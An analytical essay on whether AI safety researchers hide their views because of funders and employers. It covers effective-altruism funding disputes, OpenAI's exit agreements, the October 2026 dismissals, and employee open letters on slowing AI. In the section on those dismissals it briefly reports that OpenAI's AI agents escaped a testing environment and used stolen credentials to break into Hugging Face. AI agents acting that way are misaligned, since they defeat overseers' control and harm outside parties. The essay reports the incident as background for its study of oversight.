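The best-known account of pressure over funding comes from the study of existential risk, which overlaps with AI safety and shares its funders. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They said that the approach they considered most influential in the field, which they called techno-utopian, built its moral assumptions into its analysis of risk. They wanted a wider range of researchers and more democratic decisions.

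In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues had reacted to her paper with Kemp. The published paper was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She wrote that many reviewers had been helpful, but that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Others had privately thanked them and agreed with them, but asked not to be named.

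If Cremer's account is accurate, those last people were hiding their views in Kuran's sense. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funders were justified. In the discussion below her post, a grant-maker said the criticism wouldn't count against them in his decisions, and another said that whoever had warned them didn't speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said it was interested in funding critiques. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, offered to find money for people who wanted to write them.

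The funders may have meant these assurances, but researchers who expected a penalty could still have kept quiet. If everyone keeps quiet, nobody finds out whether the penalty exists. Funders could also easily give such assurances without meaning them. A stronger test would compare the later grants of people who had criticised funders by name with those of similar researchers who had not. Nobody seems to have done this.

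Some readers thought the paper had met with hostility because it was weak. One of the most upvoted replies called it poorly argued, saying it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments. The same person asked what the alleged attempts to prevent publication had involved, and whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Cremer replied that a paper meant to list a field's open questions had to be broad. The paper may have been weak and people in the field may also have been afraid, so it is hard to tell why any particular reviewer objected. Cremer and Kemp didn't name the people they said had tried to stop them, so outsiders have heard only one side.

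Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". This claim is as much about whom funders select as about grantees' fear of speaking out.

### Anonymous critics

In January 2023 a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of effective altruism. The group expected many readers to agree with much of it, but thought these readers had kept quiet to protect their careers, their access to the community and their chances of future funding. The group's members stayed anonymous for the same reasons.

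In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), ConcernedEAs explained why it found it hard to trust prominent funders' assurances that applicants could be as critical as they liked. The group saw few deep critiques among funded projects, and grant-makers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions. It had also heard of people whose superiors had censored them for criticising prominent figures. It planned to remain anonymous until funders sent "costly signals" that public criticism was safe.

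The missing critiques and the similarity among grant-makers are better evidence of selection by funders than of silence among grantees. A funder that finds unorthodox proposals unconvincing will fund few of them, even if it would never punish anyone for writing one. The stories of censorship are evidence of pressure, but the group heard them secondhand.

When a reader asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the group replied that there were naturally few, because people hadn't published it. This may well be true, but it makes the absence of examples count in favour of the theory. Forum users gave the critique a high score, so readers plainly didn't reject it out of hand, but the score is not evidence of what would have happened to the writers if they had used their own names.

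Pseudonyms are also a poor measure of fear of funders. One person who had posted a critical piece under a pseudonym said they wouldn't have used their real name even if power in the movement had been spread more widely. An anonymous critic in the discussion of *Democratising Risk* said that open disagreement would probably destroy their chances of a job or a grant, and cited the heavy downvotes they had received. A moderator had also warned that critic for insulting other users, which may explain some of the downvotes.

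### Before and after the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of effective altruism's largest donors. In 2022 his Future Fund began giving large sums for work on AI and other long-term risks. FTX went bankrupt that November, and he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about his conduct several years earlier. They had described him as untrustworthy, but their warnings stayed private. Critics of the movement say someone also posted a comment on the EA Forum giving good reasons to be wary of him, but users downvoted it heavily and its writer eventually deleted it.

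The mood changed almost as soon as FTX collapsed. On 12 November 2022, the day after the company filed for bankruptcy, a forum post called for an independent investigation into whether key figures in the movement had known about the likely fraud. It received more than 300 points. Bankman-Fried could no longer fund anyone, so people could criticise him without risking a grant.

FTX's bankruptcy gave everyone new information, which may explain much of the criticism of Sam Bankman-Fried that week, even though it looks like the end of preference falsification. Most of those critics had probably not suspected him a month earlier. Professional investors, who had strong reasons to look for fraud, had put large sums into FTX without spotting it. The episode is fairly good evidence that private warnings didn't reach the people deciding whether to rely on his money, but weak evidence that many grantees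 hid doubts. Nobody has published a count of those who did.

### When funders withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding several smaller areas, including research on whether digital minds could be conscious. Moskovitz, its donor, explained that supporting controversial work took up his attention and hurt his reputation, in addition to using his money. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong and had lost its funding from Good Ventures, complained publicly and at length. He and others worried that grantees would start avoiding anything that might embarrass Moskovitz.

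Their worry was reasonable, but the complaints came mostly from people who had lost money or cared about the abandoned areas. Later events are evidence against a lasting blacklist. In July 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new system for distributing grants, and his tentative list of funders included Moskovitz, at about $5 million for the first round. The evaluators include Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Habryka is unusually prominent, and a junior researcher might not expect to be forgiven so easily.

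A clearer case of a penalty for public speech came in October 2026, when SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds had already said it didn't want to work with people who advocate violence or to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

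This is a documented decision, whereas Cremer's reviewers only predicted one. It doesn't show that SFF punishes disagreement about research or strategy, and a funder may reasonably object to how someone speaks. But SFF's announcement didn't specify a rule, so other grantees have to guess where the limit is, and cautious ones may keep quiet about opinions that SFF would have tolerated.

### Grants to critics and prizes for criticism

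Coefficient Giving admits that it has too much influence. In October 2025, it said that it and Good Ventures accounted for a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct the two organizations' blind spots. It has offered to match other donors' gifts, which helps grantees depend on it less, and it publishes a list of grants with its reasons for many of them. But Manifund noticed that the list omitted a $160 million grant, Coefficient's largest for AI safety.

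Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which has published criticism of it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore's complaint is about selection. She speaks openly and has no Coefficient grant to lose by doing so.

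Prizes were a more direct attempt to attract criticism. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism helped run a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The top awards went to critiques of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates and of Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report, which many forum users had relied on. Later that year the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views on AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund paid anyone. Open Philanthropy then ran a similar contest and in 2023 awarded $225,000 to six essays, most of which argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than its staff believed.

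These contests paid people to disagree with the funders' beliefs. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, credited an earlier outside critique with correcting its figures for deworming programmes, and that critique helped inspire GiveWell's own contest. The effect on AI safety is harder to find. The judges of the 2023 contest said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have attributed any later grant decision to those essays.

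Coefficient's spending has since moved in the opposite direction from the prize essays. Its AI safety commitments have risen about sixfold since 2024, and the head of that work attributes the urgency to faster AI progress, rising company revenues and daily use of AI. Coefficient may therefore have been right not to follow the essays, at least on timelines. A funder may listen to the criticism it pays for and still not be persuaded.

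Prizes are also too small to persuade a frightened grantee to criticise her funder. Suppose she has a grant of $150,000 a year and thinks there is a 2% chance that criticism would cost her three years of funding. Her expected loss is $9,000. The 2022 contest drew more than 300 entries, and the average entry earned a few hundred dollars. The contest would have appealed to people who enjoy writing critiques or had nothing to lose, and a large number of entries from them is not evidence that grantees feel safe.

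### What nobody has measured

Almost all of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have measured self-censorship among AI safety grantees, so it is unclear how many hide a view about their funder, how serious the hidden disagreements are, or whether the problem is worse than in university departments that depend on one government agency. Selection by funders is nearly as poorly documented, because funders publish the grants they make but rarely the opinions of the people they reject.

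Fear of donors doesn't silence everyone. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described prominent safety researchers breaking openly with Anthropic just as its employees were becoming rich enough to fund much of the field. The Center for AI Safety published its attack, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. But such criticism is least risky for established organisations with other sources of money. METR goes further and refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality.

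The delay before Anthropic's employees can give away most of their shares offers an unusually good chance to measure both silence among grantees and selection by funders. Someone could record what researchers say about Anthropic in public and in a confidential survey before spring 2027, then do so again a year or two after the donations begin. If grantees became less critical in public but not in the survey, they would be hiding their views. Selection would mean that the new money went mainly to people who were already less critical in 2026, while the critics stayed just as critical and went without grants.

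## Employment at AI companies: contracts, dismissals and fear of speaking

Many AI safety researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the company whose conduct they judge can dismiss them within hours. A researcher on a grant who offends her funder usually has until the grant runs out to find another funder. Company researchers also know more than outsiders about how careful these companies are, so their silence would keep a lot of information from the public.

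### What an employee can lose

For a safety researcher at an AI company, the reputational utility in Kuran's model includes at least four things.

| What she could lose | How it depends on others' reactions |
|---|---|
| Salary | A manager decides whether to promote her, keep her or dismiss her |
| Shares | Dismissal ends her future awards, and the company may control when she can sell the shares she has |
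| Access to models | Only people the company trusts can study unreleased models and read internal records |
| Colleagues' trust | Colleagues who think she is disloyal may stop showing her drafts or inviting her to meetings |

A researcher who lost access to models would also lose influence over the company's decisions, which Kuran counts as intrinsic utility. The researchers who care most about safety may therefore have the most to lose by speaking out.

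A penalty from an employer can also work differently from colleagues' disapproval, which weakens as more of them speak. In the earlier example of Kuran's model, a researcher who was certain that a plan would fail said so once 30% of her colleagues did. Suppose her employer adds a fixed penalty *P*, on the same scale, for anyone who voices doubt. Her threshold becomes

S = (6 + P) / 20.

With a penalty of 10, she waits until 80% of her colleagues have spoken. If the penalty is above 14, she keeps quiet even when everyone else has spoken.

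The threat of dismissal weakens somewhat as more employees speak out, because a company can't dismiss everyone. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. But a penalty in each person's contract stays the same no matter how many others speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

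Until May 2024, OpenAI could penalise former employees for criticising it. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

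Documents that Piper published five days later showed that some departing employees had only a week to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could sell their equity. Its shares didn't trade on any exchange, so someone excluded from those sales could hold valuable equity and be unable to turn it into cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He believed he was giving up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *The New York Times* put its value at roughly $1.7 million.

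Altman responded that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. His signature was on the company documents that gave OpenAI that power. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause also bound the company.

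OpenAI's threat influenced people even though the company never carried it out. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left more than a year earlier, said after his release from the agreement that he had signed it only to keep his equity. The documents are much better evidence of a penalty for speaking than the anecdotes about funders. They are weaker evidence of hidden dissent, since some people who signed may have had no criticism to make.

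The ban on mentioning the agreement did separate harm by hiding from outsiders the pressure on former employees not to criticise OpenAI. A journalist in 2023 who noticed that few of them did so could easily have concluded that they were satisfied.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, they added, because it mostly covers illegal conduct. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

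- Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay or equity.
- They will create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns about risks in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
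- They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |

All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee who gave his name, said he had no particular complaint about his employer.

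Fear of an employer would produce this pattern, but with only thirteen people, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The anonymous signatories weren't falsifying their preferences, since they said what they thought and hid only who they were. The letter also doesn't show how many people agreed with it but didn't sign.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

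About a month after the report, OpenAI dismissed both men and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the Pacing the Frontier open letter adopted.

The *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report, on 1 October, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first statement, which accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according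 to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The day before that second statement, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They also described on X the reasons they said the company had given them.

| | Reason OpenAI reportedly gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
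| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about a supposed new design that would make AI models harder to monitor. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the article had damaged their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs.

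OpenAI said that each of the three fired researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping its promise to give outside evaluators more access. The leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

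The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak and Balesni may have shared information in ways that OpenAI's policies forbade, but in good faith, because their work required constant contact with outsiders. The main factual dispute is over the policies. OpenAI calls them clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues say that the company was still developing policies for the investigation while it was under way. Dated copies of the policies and a list of the alleged violations would help to settle this. OpenAI has published neither, although employers often have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private.

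Wang's case doesn't fit well with the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with outside groups, since the reason she reports doesn't involve them. Balesni says that the stated reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its commercial interests. If so, the company was very selective, because by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter.

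All three researchers criticised OpenAI under their own names within about a week of losing their jobs. As recently as 2024, a departing employee who did that could have lost their equity under OpenAI's old exit terms.

### How unclear rules silence people

The most serious claim Korbak and colleagues made in the letter is that the dismissals, and what OpenAI had said about them, had made former colleagues still at the company "afraid to speak". They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, everyone there had to guess what was allowed.

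This is secondhand evidence from people with a grievance, though they probably knew their colleagues well. OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns isn't strong evidence either, because the company, like the funders who reassured Cremer, would say the same whether or not the fear was justified.

Their reasoning about unclear rules is sound, however, as an example shows. Suppose a researcher might tell an outside evaluator 100 things in a year. Saying any one of them is worth $1,000 to her, and losing her job would cost her $1 million. A strict company gives her a list of 50 that it forbids. She says the other 50 because they carry no risk.

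A more lenient company would dismiss her for only 5 of the 100 remarks, but it doesn't tell her which. Each remark therefore carries a 5% risk of dismissal, an expected cost of $50,000, so she withholds all 100. That is twice as many as she withheld at the stricter company, even though the lenient one forbids only a tenth as many.

The result depends on the penalty being severe. If the lenient company only reprimanded people, and a reprimand cost her $5,000, the expected cost of a remark would be $250 and she would make all 100. Unclear rules therefore do the most damage when people could lose a great deal for saying something that matters little to them personally. Much useful safety work involves remarks of this kind, such as mentioning a puzzling test result to somebody at METR.

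Employees can normally learn what they are allowed to say by watching what colleagues say without being punished. If they all become cautious in the same week, nobody tests the limits and they stay uncertain.

To show that this happened at OpenAI, an investigator would need evidence that employees stopped saying things the company would have allowed. If they only became more careful with confidential documents, the dismissals had the effect OpenAI presumably wanted. The investigator could count how often OpenAI's researchers contacted outside safety groups before and after 1 October, and compare the change with that at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A fall in messages to METR alone would prove little, since METR had already published its report on the break-in. Stronger evidence would be employees starting to ask permission for conversations they used to have freely, or risk assessments becoming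 milder between the first draft and the final version.

The best test would be for OpenAI to do what the three asked and write down exactly how employees may work with outside organisations. If contact then recovered despite strict new rules, it would mean that uncertainty had been keeping people quiet. If it didn't, they were probably afraid of something else, such as managers who disliked criticism even when the rules allowed it.

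### David Robinson's departure

David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He described the company's culture as "broken". TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of its coverage, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

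Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, fixing problems as they appeared, and that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He also praised his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) included OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

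Someone who publishes a critical essay just after resigning may have kept quiet for years, argued internally and lost, or recently changed his mind. There is some evidence that Robinson changed his mind. The journalist Josh Marshall's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) discusses an interview in which Robinson said he joined OpenAI in 2023 as a sceptic of both AI enthusiasts and people who predicted catastrophe. After three years there, he could no longer rule out the catastrophic risks.

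Robinson was therefore not someone who took a safety job because he already feared AI, so his alarm deserves extra weight. But Marshall also suspected that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing many of its assumptions. If Robinson partly absorbed his colleagues' fears, his opinion is less independent than it looks, though neither explanation involves him hiding anything.

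Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. This could happen because the company drives people out or because it grows rapidly. If a company doubled its staff every year and nobody left, only about 9% of the staff would have been there that long.

### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an appeal to researchers he had trained or influenced. He argued that the companies' safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources inside the companies. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and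 told readers that it needed people like them.

By his own account, Bengio played down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. He had persuaded himself first, so he wasn't falsifying his preferences, and surveys would miss this kind of self-persuasion.

Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, describing an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept that the race will continue and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. These people know what they fear but think that saying so would change nothing. That belief could be pluralistic ignorance if many of them would support a slowdown but each assumes that too few others would.

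Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that people he knew faced a dilemma, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" and that such fears were not fringe inside the companies. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% while still working at Anthropic. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff hide their fear of AI, but it is less informative about whether they hold back criticism of Anthropic itself.

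The argument about replacements depends on who the replacement would be. Suppose a careful researcher reduces some risk by 10 units a year. If her replacement would reduce it by 8, she adds only 2 units by staying, and she might easily do more good elsewhere. If the company would give her post to someone who reduces the risk by 1, or leave it empty, staying adds 9 or 10. People on the same team could sincerely disagree about these numbers, and each has a reason to pick the ones that justify what they already want to do.

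Forum users have offered other reasons to stay. Safety researchers inside a company can keep track of what it is doing even when they can't stop it. Colleagues who make models more capable may also take the dangers more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. If all the worried people left, the remaining staff would hear mostly from one another.

Staying at an AI company can make people more careful about what they say in public. When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote a long post about his reasons and about safety-minded people working at AI companies. He disclosed that he had shown it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and stated that he was speaking only for himself. Nothing suggests that anyone asked him to change it, but a writer who knows that her employer will read a draft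 may leave things out without being asked. One forum user guessed that large companies let only employees they trust to be careful talk to journalists on the record, which would mean that the public mostly hears from careful employees.

### How a company can lose its dissenters

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay by Vojta Kovarik, explains how a company could take risks that nearly all its staff oppose. Kovarik argues that the end of the world is no worse for a company's finances than bankruptcy, so a company that followed only its financial interests would accept a serious risk of extinction in return for higher revenue. It could do this even if its employees were decent, for example by hiring people whose beliefs suit it or by exploiting the difficulty employees have in acting together.

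Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers think a launch is reckless. If all 60 refused to work on it, the company would have to listen, because it can't replace that many people at once. But if they object in groups of five, it can dismiss and replace each group in turn, and after twelve rounds none of the 60 is left. Each engineer can foresee this and would rather someone else went first, so the company may never need to dismiss more than the first group.

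A protest depends on the people who speak first. In the earlier example of ten researchers with thresholds from 0 to 9, the one with threshold 0 spoke up unprompted and the other nine followed. If she resigns before saying anything, the other nine still have their objections but stay silent, because each is waiting for at least one other person to speak. Dismissing her, or screening out people like her in hiring, would have the same effect.

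If she resigns and publicly explains why, her former colleagues may count her as the first speaker. The researcher with threshold 1 then speaks, and the rest follow. Her departure may therefore silence the people who stay or encourage them to speak, depending on whether they still see her as one of them. OpenAI's old exit agreements made silence much more likely, because they gave departing employees a financial reason not to explain why they left.

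Kovarik is confident that such mechanisms play some part in real AI companies, but nobody outside the companies knows how large a part. A reader of the essay suggested asking current and former staff how many colleagues who openly disagreed with the company's direction were still there two years later. The answer would be most useful alongside the same figure for similar colleagues who hadn't objected, since turnover may be high for everyone. Another participant warned that believers in selective hiring could explain away any negative result by saying the selection is subtler, for instance through judgements about "culture fit". A company could test for that by recording applicants' views on risk before their interviews and checking which applicants got offers.

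People who leave to be heard also need an audience. In the discussion of *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a LessWrong post about resigning in protest, one commenter thought Coxon's public exit had probably done more good than making the same points to his co-workers. Another replied that it had received so much coverage because Coxon had first found an interested journalist and timed his announcement to match the story. People who leave later may find it harder to attract attention. According to Marshall, Robinson acknowledged that announcing a resignation from an AI company had already become something of a cliché.

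## Support for slowing AI development: from a private view to open letters

Employees can also speak out together without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about preparing to slow AI development, an idea that many people worried about AI had dismissed less than four years earlier. From outside, this looks like the threshold example, in which ten researchers with the same doubt speak up one after another. But the signatories might instead have changed their minds, or the organisers might have asked for something that few people had been afraid to support.

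### From Grace's essay to the first letters

In December 2022 Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her impression was that people who feared extinction from AI approved of not speeding up its development but had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of slowing it down. She discussed several objections, including that a slowdown would need impossible amounts of coordination, would antagonise AI researchers and sounded like Luddism. She replied that societies had often held back technologies, such as human cloning, without anyone finding this radical.

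Only some of these objections suggest preference falsification, such as when a researcher favoured a slowdown but didn't propose one for fear of sounding like a Luddite. Researchers who kept quiet because they thought a slowdown impossible weren't hiding anything. People also had practical reasons for tact. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the AI safety movement has historically played an "inside game", with many members working at AI companies, in government or at think tanks. In those jobs it helps to stay on good terms with people who want to build AI quickly.

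Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* gives the terms of the first letter.

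| Date | Statement | Request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
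| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Develop the tools to slow automated AI research, in case the world needs them |

Some people who wanted AI progress to stop deliberately asked for less. According to critics on the EA Forum, they reasoned that stopping would be best but was infeasible, and that demanding it would make officials take their smaller proposals less seriously. The critics described the resulting decision not to mention stopping as lying.

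People who hold back their frank views to influence a decision, rather than to win their colleagues' approval, may also be falsifying their preferences. The motive matters for the threshold model because someone who wants to influence a decision starts speaking frankly once officials seem ready to listen, even if none of her colleagues has spoken.

### The September 2025 debate

In September 2025, two writers on LessWrong proposed that safety researchers at AI companies who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. They also wanted influential researchers to press their employers not to retaliate against anyone who did. They thought everyone else should praise those who spoke out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a company and kept quiet.

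Their main reason was that companies and governments can't coordinate on a ban if nobody knows how many people would support it. They also thought asking for a ban that applied to every company was more loyal than nagging one's own company to slow down alone. In an anonymised dialogue based on private conversations, a friend accepts this logic but still refuses to speak out, because colleagues would react badly and the friend might lose their job.

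If the dialogue is accurate, the friend was hiding a view from colleagues for the reasons in Kuran's model. But campaigners for openness wrote the dialogue, and they didn't report how many of their friends at AI companies opposed a ban.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that policymakers were unsure whether the danger was real, partly because researchers at AI companies never said the world would be better off without the AI race. He thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

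Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to do what the post asked. He thought a ban was politically unlikely, that governments would probably implement it badly, and that alignment might be easy enough for other plans to have some hope of working. If he campaigned for any policy, he would choose one more likely to be adopted.

He also expected public advocacy either to go unnoticed or to reduce his influence inside the company. He was concerned that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers", but he wasn't worried about losing his job. He asked readers to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that his employer had corrupted him.

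Nanda would have doubts about a ban even if nobody could penalise him, but his worry about losing influence would keep even a supporter of a ban quiet. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the company researchers who haven't endorsed a ban disagree with it and how many are protecting their influence. Nanda was unusually open about this problem, advising people to assume that anyone who represents a large company before a big audience isn't fully speaking their mind.

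Other company staff disagreed with one another just as openly:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated his view that racing to build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe "seems really bad", and wished that people could coordinate not to.
- A colleague opposed any ban or pause but supported Gao's right to speak.
- Another OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought it very unlikely to kill or disempower everyone in the next few decades. This employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and because unused computing power would build up until the pause ended.
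- An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless". They were about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement.

The Anthropic employee said that expressing such views inside the company had little downside, but expected it to be harder elsewhere. They also described something close to a threshold for quitting, saying they would probably do so if they thought large fractions of staff at other companies felt the same way and would act on it.

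A former OpenAI researcher recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly. The fear persisted even when the researcher hardly cared about keeping the job, and in hindsight there had often been nothing specific to fear. Kuran's model assumes that people know the penalty for speaking, but this researcher seems to have overestimated it.

Another participant warned that the proposed norm could produce falsification in the other direction. If the community distrusted everyone who did not endorse a ban, some people would endorse one without believing in it.

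During this debate, Nanda and Soares discussed how many company employees would say "please shut everyone down including me", adding that they did this work only because others were allowed to and would rather everyone stopped. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50, out of thousands, did so. Soares agreed that getting above 50 might be hard at the time.

### What the 2026 signatories agreed to

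Ten months later, on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), giving their own names or their employers' names. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

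The letter had about 23 times as many signatures as Nanda's limit, but it isn't evidence against his prediction, because a person could sign it while opposing a slowdown. Nanda himself signed it and called having the option to slow down "obviously good", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That fits what he had said in 2025, so there is no need to suppose he had changed his mind or been hiding his view.

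Signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) disagreed considerably in their attached comments, 70 of which appear in akrolsmir's archived copy from the first day. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt to slow it could do more harm than good. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Only a minority of the commenters clearly called for an actual slowdown.

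*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and concluded that "they don't want a pause". *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, instead reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. A policymaker who saw only that report would overestimate how many signatories wanted a slowdown. The letter could therefore correct the mistaken second-order belief that company staff are unconcerned, but create a new one about how many of them want a slowdown.

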